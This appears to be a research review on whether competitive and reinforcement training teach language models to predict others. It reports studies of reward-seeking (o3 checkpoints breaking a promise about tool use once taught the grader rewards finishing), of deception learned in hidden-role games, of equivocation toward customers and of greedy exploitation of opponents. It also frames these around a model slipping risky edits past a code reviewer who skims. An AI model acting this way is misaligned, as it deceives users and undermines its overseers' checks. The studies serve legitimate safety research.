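Xie and colleagues tested forecasts and beliefs with a second fine-tuned version of the same model, which had learned to write down the opponent's strategy, its next action and the best reply before acting. This version's play against ToM2 had also improved in both roles. On six recorded histories of ten rounds each, its forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.131, compared with 0.168 for the original model. Its reports of the opponent's beliefs had an error of 0.016. Always answering "50%" would have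 done better on both, with errors of 0.052 for forecasts and 0.011 for beliefs.

A forecast can do worse than a constant guess on this measure and still be useful. If the opponent will choose action 1 with probability 0.55, a forecast of 0.95 has a squared error of 0.16, while a forecast of 0.5 has an error of only 0.0025. But the overconfident forecast still leads to the right reply, whereas a forecast of 0.5 gives no reason to prefer one reply over another. Overconfidence probably doesn't fully explain the model's errors, because within matches its forecasts tended to move in the opposite direction from the true probabilities. The test covered only six histories, and its questions differed from the format the model had trained on, so the result is a good example of play improving without accurate forecasts but a poor estimate of how common that is.

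The model could also go wrong when choosing a reply to its prediction. In another analysis, Xie and colleagues examined the untrained Qwen2.5-7B when it had to write out a predicted action and then the best reply. As hider, it gave the correct reply to its own prediction in 959 of 1,000 decisions. As seeker, it did so in only 394, which is below chance. Its final action always matched the reply it had declared best, so checking only whether those two entries agreed would have missed these errors.

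### What reinforcement learning did to the chain

Xie and colleagues also trained versions of the model by reinforcement learning. After 600 updates, one version averaged +38.3 as seeker and +33.4 as hider against a program that repeats a winning action and switches after a loss. It averaged +1.0 and +0.5 against ToM2, and lost to GPT-5.4 in both roles. Nobody ran the same matches with the model just before this training, so we can't tell from these scores how much the reinforcement learning added. The training also used a fixed set of recorded games and gave much of the reward for predicting the opponent's move, so it was quite different from self-play.

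A much smaller experiment does include scores from before and after training. Over 25 updates, the model's average payoff as seeker rose from −13.7 to −4.3, while its accuracy in predicting the opponent's actions fell from 70% to 60%. Its payoff as hider got worse. Each role had only six matches, so the changes in either role could be partly luck.

In a third run, after 120 updates, the model's entries agreed with one another more than 99% of the time. Its declared action fit its forecast, its declared reply fit that action, and its final choice fit the reply. But the forecasts they all depended on were worse than a constant guess, with an error of 0.117 compared with 0.078, and the model lost by an average of 4.4 points per match.

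So a higher win rate after competitive training does not establish that a model has learned to model its opponents. It may have become harder to predict, or better at acting on forecasts it could already make. Direct forecasts are not enough to establish this either, as the DeepSeek model's performance at rock-paper-scissors shows.

### Supplying the information

One way to separate these possibilities is to give the model the information about its opponent that it would otherwise have to infer. If it then acts well, it had been failing to infer the information, and if it still acts badly, it is failing to use it. Any remaining difference between two models given the same information should come from how they use it.

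Xie and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 54 decisions from six recorded matches. The model chose the best action 36 times when it worked from its own reports of the opponent's beliefs, and 52 times when the prompt supplied the opponent's true beliefs. In a separate test on 24 matches, having the model report the opponent's beliefs alongside its forecast reduced the forecast error only from 0.064 to 0.059, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reported beliefs were again less accurate than a constant guess.

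In a related pilot, GPT-5.4 chose the right reply to its own forecast in all 54 decisions, whether it forecast directly, wrote a summary first or spelled out a chain of beliefs. It was weaker at inferring the opponent's state from the history. Qwen2.5-7B had a similar weakness even after Xie and colleagues trained it specifically to forecast. Its forecast error was 0.012 when the prompt specified the opponent's type and settings, and 0.052 when it didn't. Further training in which half the examples lacked the specification reduced the error on prompts without it to 0.034, compared with 0.049 after the same amount of training with the specification always present. Training on the mixed examples improved forecasts of ToM1 and ToM2 but worsened forecasts of ToM0.

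The same method could help explain a gain from competitive training. Suppose a base model and a trained model each prepare 200 changes for the code reviewer, first without help and then with an accurate note on her habits. These invented figures show how many changes she approves at the first attempt:

| Model | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 90 | 150 |
| Trained model, if training improved inference | 120 | 150 |
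| Trained model, if training improved response | 120 | 180 |

In the middle row, the trained model's advantage disappears once both models have the note, so the training must have helped it find out what the note contains. In the bottom row, the advantage of 30 remains. The comparison works only if the scores with the note leave room for improvement. If both models got 198 approvals with the note, a real difference in how they respond to it could be hidden.

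A more serious difficulty is that a note about the reviewer's habits both supplies information and suggests that it matters. A model that already had this information but did not use it might improve just as much as a model that lacked it. Xie and colleagues partly controlled for this by giving GPT-5.4 beliefs taken from other matches. True beliefs reduced its expected loss by 0.30 points per decision compared with these shuffled ones (95% interval 0.20 to 0.39), so the content of the beliefs mattered. However, a wrong note can mislead the model as well as remind it to consider habits, so part of this difference may come from harm done by the shuffled beliefs. A cleaner test would add a note that prompts the model to consider the reviewer's habits without describing them.

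The control gave a different result for a Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning. Swapping true beliefs for shuffled ones changed about 10% of its final actions, but the true beliefs did not clearly improve its forecasts. Sobotka and colleagues likewise found that stating the decoded beliefs in the prompt changed the models' actions substantially without consistently raising their payoffs. A model can respond to information about its opponent without benefiting from it, so we should not assume that GPT-5.4's success is typical.

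### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Disposition is harder to test with a note, because a capable model may treat the note as a sign that someone is testing it. In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, published a method that avoids this problem by training the information into the model instead of putting it in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the method, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) is the full paper.

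They wanted to measure *reward-seeking*, which they define as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work. When the grader rewards exactly what users want, a model that serves users behaves the same as one that seeks reward, so a test needs cases where what users want conflicts with what the grader rewards.

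The method uses synthetic documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, all written as though some invented fact were true. One set might describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated:

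grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users don't) − (rate of comprehensions when users want them and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preferences. The documents describe only what each party prefers, never how an AI model behaves, so the model can't produce the gap by imitating an example. The parties' preferences must conflict because, in early trials with one party at a time, models often reasoned that if one authority wanted a style, the authority they were trying to satisfy probably wanted it too.

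Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) from a single reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The documents described the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three points of coding style and every pairing of these four authorities in both directions.

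On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other three authorities. The gaps among those three changed much less, which suggests that the model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The trend was clear on short programming problems but mixed on some longer ones.

The largest difference came from a test of honesty. The model needs an editing tool to finish a coding task, but a supervisor will grant the necessary rights only if the model promises never to use that tool. Here the documents taught that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, or the reverse. These are the rates at which the copies broke their promise:

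| Checkpoint | Taught that the grader rewards finishing | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Switching the taught belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late checkpoint.

### Did the later checkpoints just know more?

The change might be partly due to the later checkpoints having learned more from the documents. Højmark and colleagues tested this by asking each checkpoint directly what the grader preferred. All four answered almost perfectly. They also recalled the other authorities' preferences well, with no trend across checkpoints.

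The later checkpoints mentioned the information more often in their reasoning. In the longest fifth of reasoning on ten of the task sets, the share that mentioned a taught preference rose from about 1% at the early checkpoint to 11% at the late one. When Højmark and colleagues counted only the runs whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, the grader gap still grew. That check is fragile, because at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's runs on those ten sets qualified. Still, the model appears to have become more disposed both to consider the grader's wishes without a prompt and to side with the grader when it did.

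The early checkpoint could already follow a grader's preferences. When Højmark and colleagues instructed the models to maximize the grader's reward, the early checkpoint complied at least as readily as the late one. The late checkpoint no longer needed the instruction, but its behavior was not a new capability by Li and Liu's definition.

When the prompt supplied the same preferences, both checkpoints leaned toward the grader, but the late one did not lean more consistently, and in some versions it leaned less. Højmark and colleagues think the main reason is that the late checkpoint reasoned more about what the test was for. It was also somewhat worse at following instructions of any kind. An experimenter who relied on prompts could have wrongly concluded that the training had no effect on disposition.

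Fine-tuning a model to instill a belief creates a new model, and it may change more than that belief. Recall tests don't isolate knowledge perfectly either, because a model can recall a fact and still give a different answer to please someone. Højmark and colleagues trained one open model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that European law favored comprehensions while the leadership favored loops. Asked about the law, it answered correctly only 27% of the time. When they trained it on the same documents about the law without the competing ones about the leadership, it answered correctly every time. In some of its wrong answers, it had recalled both preferences and then given the one it thought the leadership would like.

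The evidence that disposition changed is fairly strong for the o3 checkpoints, although it comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. The experiment does not show where a model's ordinary beliefs about its graders come from, because the researchers supplied the beliefs themselves. The o3 model may have inherited an understanding of graders from text about tests and examiners, or acquired it over many rounds of graded work. The comparison did not include a base model, which could have helped decide between these explanations.

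The grader was also an automated process, not a person, and o3 had no opponent. An experimenter could apply the method to competitive training by teaching one copy of each model that the code reviewer skims after the third file and another copy that she reads every line. If the models recalled these facts equally well, but only the competitively trained one moved its riskiest edits to the later files when it believed she skimmed, the training would have changed how the model uses its knowledge of her.

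## What competitive training teaches and how far it carries over

A model that wins more games after competitive training may have become better at modeling other players in general, or it may have picked up habits that beat the opponents it trained against. Of the two, only the general skill could help it predict a code reviewer it has never met. If it learned only those habits, any improvement in predicting the reviewer would have to come from something else, such as better reasoning or more reliable use of what it learned in pretraining.

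Researchers can separate these possibilities by changing the game or the opponent after training, and He, Li and colleagues (2026) did both in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*.

### Three games for training and three for testing

All six of their games have hidden roles, with a majority playing against one or two hidden players. The training games were Werewolves, Undercover and Insider, and the held-out games were Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon. In Werewolves, for example, two werewolves who know each other hide among four villagers. Each night the werewolves kill someone, and one villager, the Seer, learns whether a chosen player is a werewolf. Each day every player speaks once, and then they vote on whom to execute. The villagers win when no werewolf is left.

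He and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model that had already had general post-training, so "untrained" here means only that it had no training on these games. They first trained it to imitate the winners' turns from 292 games played by stronger models. They then used reinforcement learning in games where the model took one seat, frozen copies of the imitation-trained model were its teammates, and Google's Gemma-3-27B played the other side. The models played each starting position eight times, and the update favored the trained model's turns from wins over its turns from losses. Apart from a penalty for unreadable moves, the reward depended only on who won.

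For the tests, the model filled every seat on one side and played 360 games of each kind against Gemma:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Wins, training games | Wins, held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33% | 39% |
| Untrained, with a strategy guide in the prompt | 42% | 43% |
| After imitation | 57% | 40% |
| After 180 updates of reinforcement learning | 81% | 54% |
| After 240 updates | 86% | 45% |

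GPT-5 wrote the strategy guides after studying records of the untrained model's games. Neither the guides nor imitation made a statistically clear difference on the held-out games, but 180 updates of reinforcement learning did. The model learned something from winning at Werewolves, Undercover and Insider that helped it in games it had never played.

The size of that benefit is much less certain than it appears in the table. He and colleagues chose the 180-update version because it did best on the held-out games, which biases the 54% figure upward. When they repeated the whole run, the model again reached 81% on the training games. On the held-out games, it reached 51% after 60 updates but fell to 38% by 180, slightly below where it had started. Ten further runs, with half as many games per update, ended between 41% and 51% on the held-out games and averaged 46%. About six points is therefore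 a better estimate of the usual gain over imitation than the almost fifteen points in the main run.

The benefit was also mostly limited to games similar to those used in training. In a tournament of 17 competitive games, the trained 4B model's rating rose for hidden-role games, but its ratings for bluffing, social-strategy and simple matrix games did not change significantly.

### Who sits in the other seats

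He and colleagues also varied which seats the learning model occupied. In whole-team training it controlled everyone on one side against Gemma, and in self-play it controlled both sides. At first this made little difference. After 40 updates, the self-play model won 68.6% of the training games against Gemma, and the single-seat model 68.1%. The self-play model had never faced Gemma in reinforcement learning, so its early improvement can't have come from practice at exploiting Gemma's particular weaknesses.

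The methods diverged later. Whole-team training matched single-seat training on the training games, at 80%, but its held-out win rate leveled off near 47%. Self-play reached 43% on the held-out games and then collapsed at around 90 updates, when the model began writing until it hit the length limit. Restarting it didn't help. Single-seat training may have the advantage because its teammates are frozen, so the model can't develop private conventions with copies learning alongside it. Whole-team training and self-play had far fewer runs than single-seat training, though, so the ranking could change.

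The choice of opponent mattered a great deal in tic-tac-toe, a much simpler game. *GIFT* (2026) describes a 1.5B model trained against either Gemini-2.5-Flash or Qwen3-14B. Its success rate was 46% with the first and 75% with the second, while the effect on general tests was relatively small.

### Finding the liar carried over, and lying did not

The most informative result in He and colleagues' paper appears when they separate the two sides and bring in Qwen3.8-27B, an opponent that took no part in training. These win rates cover all six games:

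| Side the model played | Opponent | After imitation | After 180 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Gemma-3-27B (training opponent) | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority | Qwen3.8-27B (unseen) | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden | Gemma-3-27B (training opponent) | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden | Qwen3.8-27B (unseen) | 37.5% | 37.5% |

On the majority side, the model gained about 16 points against either opponent. On the hidden side, it gained more than 22 points against Gemma and nothing against Qwen3.8-27B. He and colleagues conclude that the deception it learned was adapted to the training opponent. The earlier imitation stage had raised the hidden side's win rate against Qwen3.8-27B from 26.7% to 37.5%, so better hidden play against this opponent was possible, but reinforcement learning against Gemma didn't produce it.

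A model trying to get a faulty change approved is in the same position as the hidden player, because it has to predict what a particular reviewer will believe. On this evidence, practice at fooling one opponent doesn't teach a model to predict what another will believe. But the evidence comes from one training run and one unseen opponent, and a model trained against many different opponents might learn something more general.

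The hide-and-seek model that Xie and colleagues trained showed a similar contrast, beating the simple win-repeating program by a wide margin but losing to GPT-5.4 by an average of 8.6 points as seeker and 17.5 as hider. This is weak evidence of fitting because there are no scores from before training.

### Did the majority learn to read people?

In the held-out games, the share of the majority side's votes that went to a hidden player rose from 47% to 64%. Much of the change in Werewolves was better coordination, so the improvement may reflect less of a general skill at modeling others than it seems to. Seers announced what they had learned more often (63% of the time, up from 35%), and villagers voted unanimously in 64% of rounds, up from 35%. Once the Seer has identified a werewolf, a villager who believes the Seer doesn't need to infer anything from the werewolf's behavior.

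Some of the coordination was crude. In one game the Seer said it felt suspicious that two players were pushing to target Shirley, and said it would vote for those two. The other villagers repeated the accusation word for word, as did Shirley, who referred to herself by name. They voted out a werewolf and won.

This suggests that the model may have learned to recognize writing style, which has little to do with reading people. In training, its teammates were always versions of the same model and its opponents were always Gemma. In the tests, too, one model filled all the majority seats and another filled all the hidden ones. A villager could therefore do well by trusting players who write the way it does and voting against those who don't. That habit would carry over to games against Qwen3.8-27B, which also writes differently from the trained model, but it wouldn't help it predict a human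 reviewer.

Copying can't be the full explanation, because near-verbatim copies fell from 43% of speeches at 180 updates to 24% at 240, while the majority's win rate against Gemma kept rising. But players can share a recognizable style without copying each other. Filling the villagers' seats with several different models would test this directly. If the trained model still found the werewolves, recognizing its own style would be a poor explanation for its success.

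### When winning depends on an inference

A game may be more likely to teach a model to read others when winning depends closely on doing so. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai et al. (2026) rewarded models only for winning and got unreliable results. In Werewolf, where a win earned 1 and a loss 0, the average reward peaked at 0.88 but ended at 0.38. He et al. had more success with much the same reward, perhaps because their model first imitated good players and they compared repeated plays from the same starting position.

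The Assassin role in the game Avalon was an exception in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. In Avalon, a good team tries to complete missions while hidden evil players sabotage them. One good player, Merlin, knows who is evil. If the good team completes its missions, the evil Assassin can still win by correctly naming Merlin. Zhang and colleagues trained separate models on four fixed roles, again rewarding only wins, and only the Assassin improved clearly and steadily. It learned to say very little during the game, often just a brief agreement, and to concentrate on the final guess. For the other roles, winning also depended on voting, persuasion, concealment and teammates' choices, so the outcome was weak evidence of whether any particular inference had been right.

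Rewarding the inference directly worked more consistently. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for identifying players' hidden teams from Avalon transcripts, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 78%. In Werewolf, they scored its guesses about who the wolves were from 0 to 1. Training raised the score from 0.42 to 0.53 for guesses made after one day of discussion, and from 0.34 to 0.75 for guesses made after three. Better formatting should help about equally on every day, so the larger gain on day three suggests that the model learned to use evidence better as it accumulated.

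They then trained a model to play the whole good side in nine-player Werewolf, rewarding it for both inference and influence. It won between 72% and 96% of its games against nine models playing the wolves. These opponents were more varied than those in He and colleagues' head-to-head tests, but the comparison lists no win rates for the untrained model against the same nine. As before, one model played the entire good side, so the villagers could have recognized one another by style.

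Kuhn poker is somewhere between these cases. Correctly estimating how often the opponent bluffs improves a player's results, but the cards have a large effect on any one round. A player can also do reasonably well by learning a fixed mixture of bets and bluffs that doesn't depend on the opponent.

The best case for a broader skill comes from *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Its self-play method adds a term to each update that accounts for how the other player's learning will respond. One of its training games is a competitive form of Taboo, in which an attacker tries to make a defender say a secret word and the defender tries to guess the word first. The paper tests the models on seven games from game theory that were not part of training:

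| Average score on the seven games | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 51.5 | 57.7 |
| After imitating recorded games of Taboo | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 56.7 | 59.9 |
| After the method with the foresight term | 59.1 | 61.7 |

The untrained averages come from the seven scores, because the paper's printed average for Qwen3-14B, 51.5, doesn't match them. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved on imitation by only 0.2 points for Llama and 1.9 for Qwen, and the foresight term added about two more points for each. So competitive training can help in unfamiliar strategic games, but the scores don't show whether the models predicted other players better or reasoned better about payoffs.

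### Questions about minds, without an opponent

If competition teaches inference only when the reward depends on it, perhaps training should reward correct inferences about people directly. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, tried this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions that test theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and know. Some questions asked, for example, where a character thinks an object is after someone has moved it while the character was away. The model received a reward for a correct answer and a small one for correct formatting.

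The model improved greatly on the kinds of questions it had practiced. Training on FANToM, a set of questions about conversations that people join and leave, raised its accuracy on that set from 27% to 91.5%. But across seven combinations of training sets, its accuracy on OpenToM, a held-out set of stories, stayed between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model reasoning step by step. The FANToM-trained model also did no better at listing which characters knew a fact, even though these questions were about the same type of conversation. It scored 40.9%, compared with 43.0% before training.

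Results on a third test set, Hi-ToM, suggest that the model had learned a shortcut instead. Hi-ToM uses nested questions, such as where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are. Before training, the model did worse as the nesting got deeper, scoring 66% on the simplest questions and 34% on the deepest. After training on the first three levels, it scored 73% on the simplest and 94% on the deepest, which it had never practiced. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found that the likely reason is a pattern in Hi-ToM's answers, which are nearly always where the object was when the first person named in the question left the scene. Following this rule is enough to answer 99% of the deeper questions correctly, without considering what Emma or Jack believes.

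Better training data can produce some transfer. Zhong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a similar model on OpenToM, which had passed their check for shortcuts. The model's accuracy rose from 46% to 89% on OpenToM, from 67.5% to 70.4% on ToMATO (a set of conversations), and from 62% to 71% on ExploreToM (a set of stories). The gains on ToMATO and ExploreToM are far smaller than the gain on OpenToM, but they contradict any general claim that small models can't learn a transferable skill this way. Sarangi and Salam report in a later version of their study, *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?* (2026), that improvements on held-out tests sometimes occur, but unpredictably during training and without extending to other held-out tests. Similarly, a held-out gain came and went in the second run by He and colleagues.

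None of these experiments involved competitive training, since the model had no opponent and its answers were checked against an answer key. The experiments show that even a reward for correct answers about people's beliefs can teach a rule that works only on the training questions. They can't show that competition would do the same, because an opponent, unlike a set of stories, can adapt to exploit a fixed rule. A frozen opponent such as Gemma is closer to the set of stories, since a strategy that works against it will keep working.

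### Becoming greedy without knowing more

Competitive training can also change how a model treats other players without teaching it anything about them. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used self-play on social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by being selfish but both do worse if both are selfish. One was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Models from several families started with average scores above 1, so they must have cooperated at least some of the time. Self-play drove them toward constant defection.

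Within a single round, defecting scores higher whatever the other player does. It scores 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. So a model can learn to defect without getting any better at predicting its opponent.

A clearer example is a second game in which two players divide ten coins, worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other. Each player sees only their own hand in a game of rock-paper-scissors, and the winning hand determines who values the coins more. Each player sends one message, and then both say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they receive shares in proportion to their requests. Giving every coin to the player who values them more produces 100 points. If both ask for all ten, they get five each, for a total of 55 points.

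After self-play, the models truthfully told each other which hand they held. This gave them the information they needed about the other player, but each disregarded it and asked for all the coins. Only the Qwen models had ever cooperated much in this game, and only briefly. The Llama and Gemma models went straight from playing poorly to asking for everything.

The outcome again depended on the training opponent. In a single run, Piche and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the coin game against a fixed copy of GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model. After about 150 updates, Qwen began to exploit GPT-5 nano, sometimes by misstating which hand beats which, and GPT-5 nano accepted the false claim. They then used the same training method against fixed opponents that cooperate with cooperative players and retaliate against greedy ones. In six runs, the learning model learned to cooperate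 because greedy play no longer earned it more.

This kind of shift could affect oversight even if the model inherited all its knowledge of people. Suppose a model learned in pretraining that reviewers skim long changes. If competition makes it greedier, it may start to exploit that knowledge. Piche and colleagues tested only games, so their results don't show whether the greed would appear elsewhere.

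### From hidden roles to customer service

He and colleagues did take their models outside the games. They used 290 simulated dialogues in which an assistant has a reason to conceal bad news from a person, such as a known fault in a product's zipper. GPT-6-Luna, a larger model, played the person and also judged the assistant's honesty:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
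|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 updates | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 updates | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Reinforcement learning led the model to state fewer outright falsehoods but to conceal and equivocate more, so it didn't become more truthful. The same shift had occurred in the games. Between imitation and 240 updates, the share of the hidden players' speeches that stated a known falsehood fell from 13% to 7%, while the share that accused someone they knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 40%. He and colleagues interpret this as a preference for claims that the record of the game can't refute.

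Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that competitive training affects how a model deals with an overseer. The equivalent with the code reviewer would be for the model to stop falsely writing "all tests pass", which she can check in a minute, and write instead that the change looks low-risk, which she can hardly check at all.

The model may have learned something general about what other people can verify. But reinforcement could produce the same shift without that knowledge. A player caught making a false statement tends to lose, and the update then makes similar statements less likely in any conversation. To test which explanation is right, an experimenter could tell the model which facts the person can check and change those facts between dialogues. A model that tracks what the person can verify should change which facts it lies about, while a model with a habit of vagueness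 should be vague in every dialogue.

### Small models playing other models

Every opponent in these experiments was a language model or a simple program. The experiments by He and colleagues used no human players or judges. Zhang and colleagues collected ratings of complete Werewolf games, and the average rating for overall value rose from 1.43 to 2.52 out of 5 after training. The raters read transcripts and never played against the model. The paper describes them as people, but one of its checks implies that Qwen3.7-Plus supplied at least some of the ratings.

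The trained models were also small. Most had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and the largest, Qwen3-32B, is far weaker than the best current models. A stronger model starts with richer inherited knowledge of people, so it could have less to learn from competition, or it could show more good behavior for the reward to reinforce. Results from He and colleagues hardly help to decide between these possibilities. With the same training, the held-out win rate rose by 4 points for a 1.7B model and by 7 for the 32B model, and that 3-point gap is smaller than the difference between two runs of the 4B model.

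## Comparing the trained model with its base model

One way to find out whether competitive training taught a model something about people is to check whether the model could do it before. If the base model predicts the code reviewer as well as the trained model does, once it has a fair chance to show what it knows, then the training elicited the ability and did not create it. This argument has four premises:

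1. The trained model predicts the reviewer better than an earlier checkpoint does under ordinary conditions.
2. That earlier checkpoint is the right one to compare it with.
3. With a fair budget of attempts, prompts and examples, the base model does just as well as the trained model.
4. The base model does so by predicting the reviewer, and not by lucky guessing.

It is harder to show that training created the ability. If the base model falls short, the ability may be new, or the experimenter may have missed the right prompt. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, note that people have sometimes brought out latent capabilities long after a model's release. A failure therefore shows only that the experimenter could not elicit the ability from the base model within the budget used.

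### Which checkpoint is the baseline?

In SPIRAL, self-play started from the base model. He et al. and several of the other groups started from chat models, which had already gone through general post-training. The starting point matters because general post-training can make a model worse at predicting people.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of open models from 23 families. Each pair consisted of a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer. The models predicted 10,050 decisions people had made in multi-round games. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value each round. In the persuasion game, a buyer decides 20 times whether to believe a seller's message about a product. The other games were price negotiations and two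 repeated matrix games, one of them the prisoner's dilemma.

Each model received the rules and the history of the game so far. Shapira and colleagues recorded the probability it gave to each possible decision as the next token. If a model gave "accept" a probability of 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, they rescaled these to 0.60 and 0.40. They calculated the correlation between each model's probabilities and what people did, then counted how often each type of model had the higher correlation in its pair. They left out pairs in which either model put less than 80% of its probability on the possible decisions, and pairs in which both models predicted poorly.

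| Setting | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| Matrix games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the games with several rounds, the base model was better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The post-trained model was usually better in games played only once and in choices between lotteries. It was also better more often in the first round of bargaining (61 pairs to 32), but from the second round on, the base model was better in 82 pairs and the post-trained model in 4.

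Shapira and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward normative behavior, meaning what people approve of or what game theory recommends. In the one-shot games, people's choices followed game theory fairly closely, and the post-trained models' predictions were closer to the theory than the base models' were. But after a few rounds with the same opponent, people retaliate, return favors and remember who misled them, and post-training seems to make a model expect less of this.

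Differences in formatting don't explain the result. Base models normally receive plain text, while chat models receive text with special markers for each speaker's turn. When both models in each pair received plain text, the base model was better about five times as often as the chat model, and the ratio was similar when both received the chat format.

The evidence has some weaknesses. The 235 comparisons are far less independent than the reported *p*-value of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ implies, because they reuse the same human decisions and models in one family share much of their training. The test also reads a single token, so a post-trained model that normally reasons before answering can't do so, and might do better if it could. Finally, the people in these games were playing against language models, though they didn't know this for certain.

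A much larger data set gives a similar result. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. They measured the probability each model gave to the participants' responses. Post-trained models did worse than their base models in almost every direct comparison. The average loss was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models, but it is growing. Among Qwen's instruction-following models, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved.

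Binz and colleagues found a loss in every type of experiment, whereas Shapira and colleagues found a gain for lotteries and one-shot games. The difference may come partly from the data. Each transcript in the larger set covers a whole session, so the model's input usually includes the participant's earlier responses, much as it includes earlier rounds in a repeated game. The scoring also differs, and correlation doesn't penalize overconfidence.

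*SimBench* (2025) adds that base models tend to predict people's answers better than instruction-tuned models do on questions where people disagree, and worse where most people agree. Post-training may therefore hurt predictions of some reviewers more than others. For example, a chat model may be good at predicting a reviewer who applies the company's written rules, but worse at predicting one who has distrusted a certain colleague's code since last month's outage.

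If competitive training starts from a chat model, then, a gain over that model may only recover what earlier post-training had suppressed. To detect this, an experimenter needs three checkpoints: the base model, the model just before competition and the model after it. These invented scores show how many of the reviewer's 200 verdicts each checkpoint predicts:

| Base model | Before competition | After competition | Likely explanation |
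|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 130 | 150 | Competition recovered a suppressed ability |
| 130 | 150 | 150 | Earlier post-training produced the gain |
| 140 | 140 | 156 | Competition produced the gain, by elicitation or by teaching |

The comparison uses three checkpoints: the base model, the model just before competitive training, and the model after it. Without the base model, an ability that competitive training merely recovered looks new. The middle checkpoint is needed to separate the effects of competitive training from those of earlier post-training. When self-play starts from the base model, as in SPIRAL, there is no earlier post-training to separate out, and the first two checkpoints are the same.

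Equal scores don't show that the base model and the final model predict the same cases correctly, because each could get a different 150 right. For example, the base model might predict the reviewer well only when she judges the code correctly, while the final model also predicts when she will miss a fault but makes more mistakes elsewhere. The experimenter should therefore compare the models case by case, and look separately at the cases where the reviewer was wrong.

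For most leading commercial models, only the developer can make this comparison, because outsiders have no access to the base model. All 120 pairs that Shapira and colleagues tested were open models.

### Giving the base model many attempts

A fair budget usually includes repeated attempts, so researchers often compare models by pass@*k*. They can't observe a model's true success rate on a problem, so they sample *n* attempts, count the *c* successes and calculate

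pass@*k* ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from the *n* are all failures. With 2 successes in 20 attempts, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 8,568/15,504, or about 45%. It would be simpler to put the observed success rate of 10% into the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, which gives 41%, but estimates made that way are too low on average.

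Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to make an influential argument that reinforcement learning mostly elicits abilities the base model already has. They compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

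Yue and colleagues concluded that training made the models better at finding solutions they could already find, but reduced the range of problems they could solve at all. To check for lucky guesses, they also read every solution with a correct answer that the base model gave to 25 grade-school problems it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution had sound reasoning.

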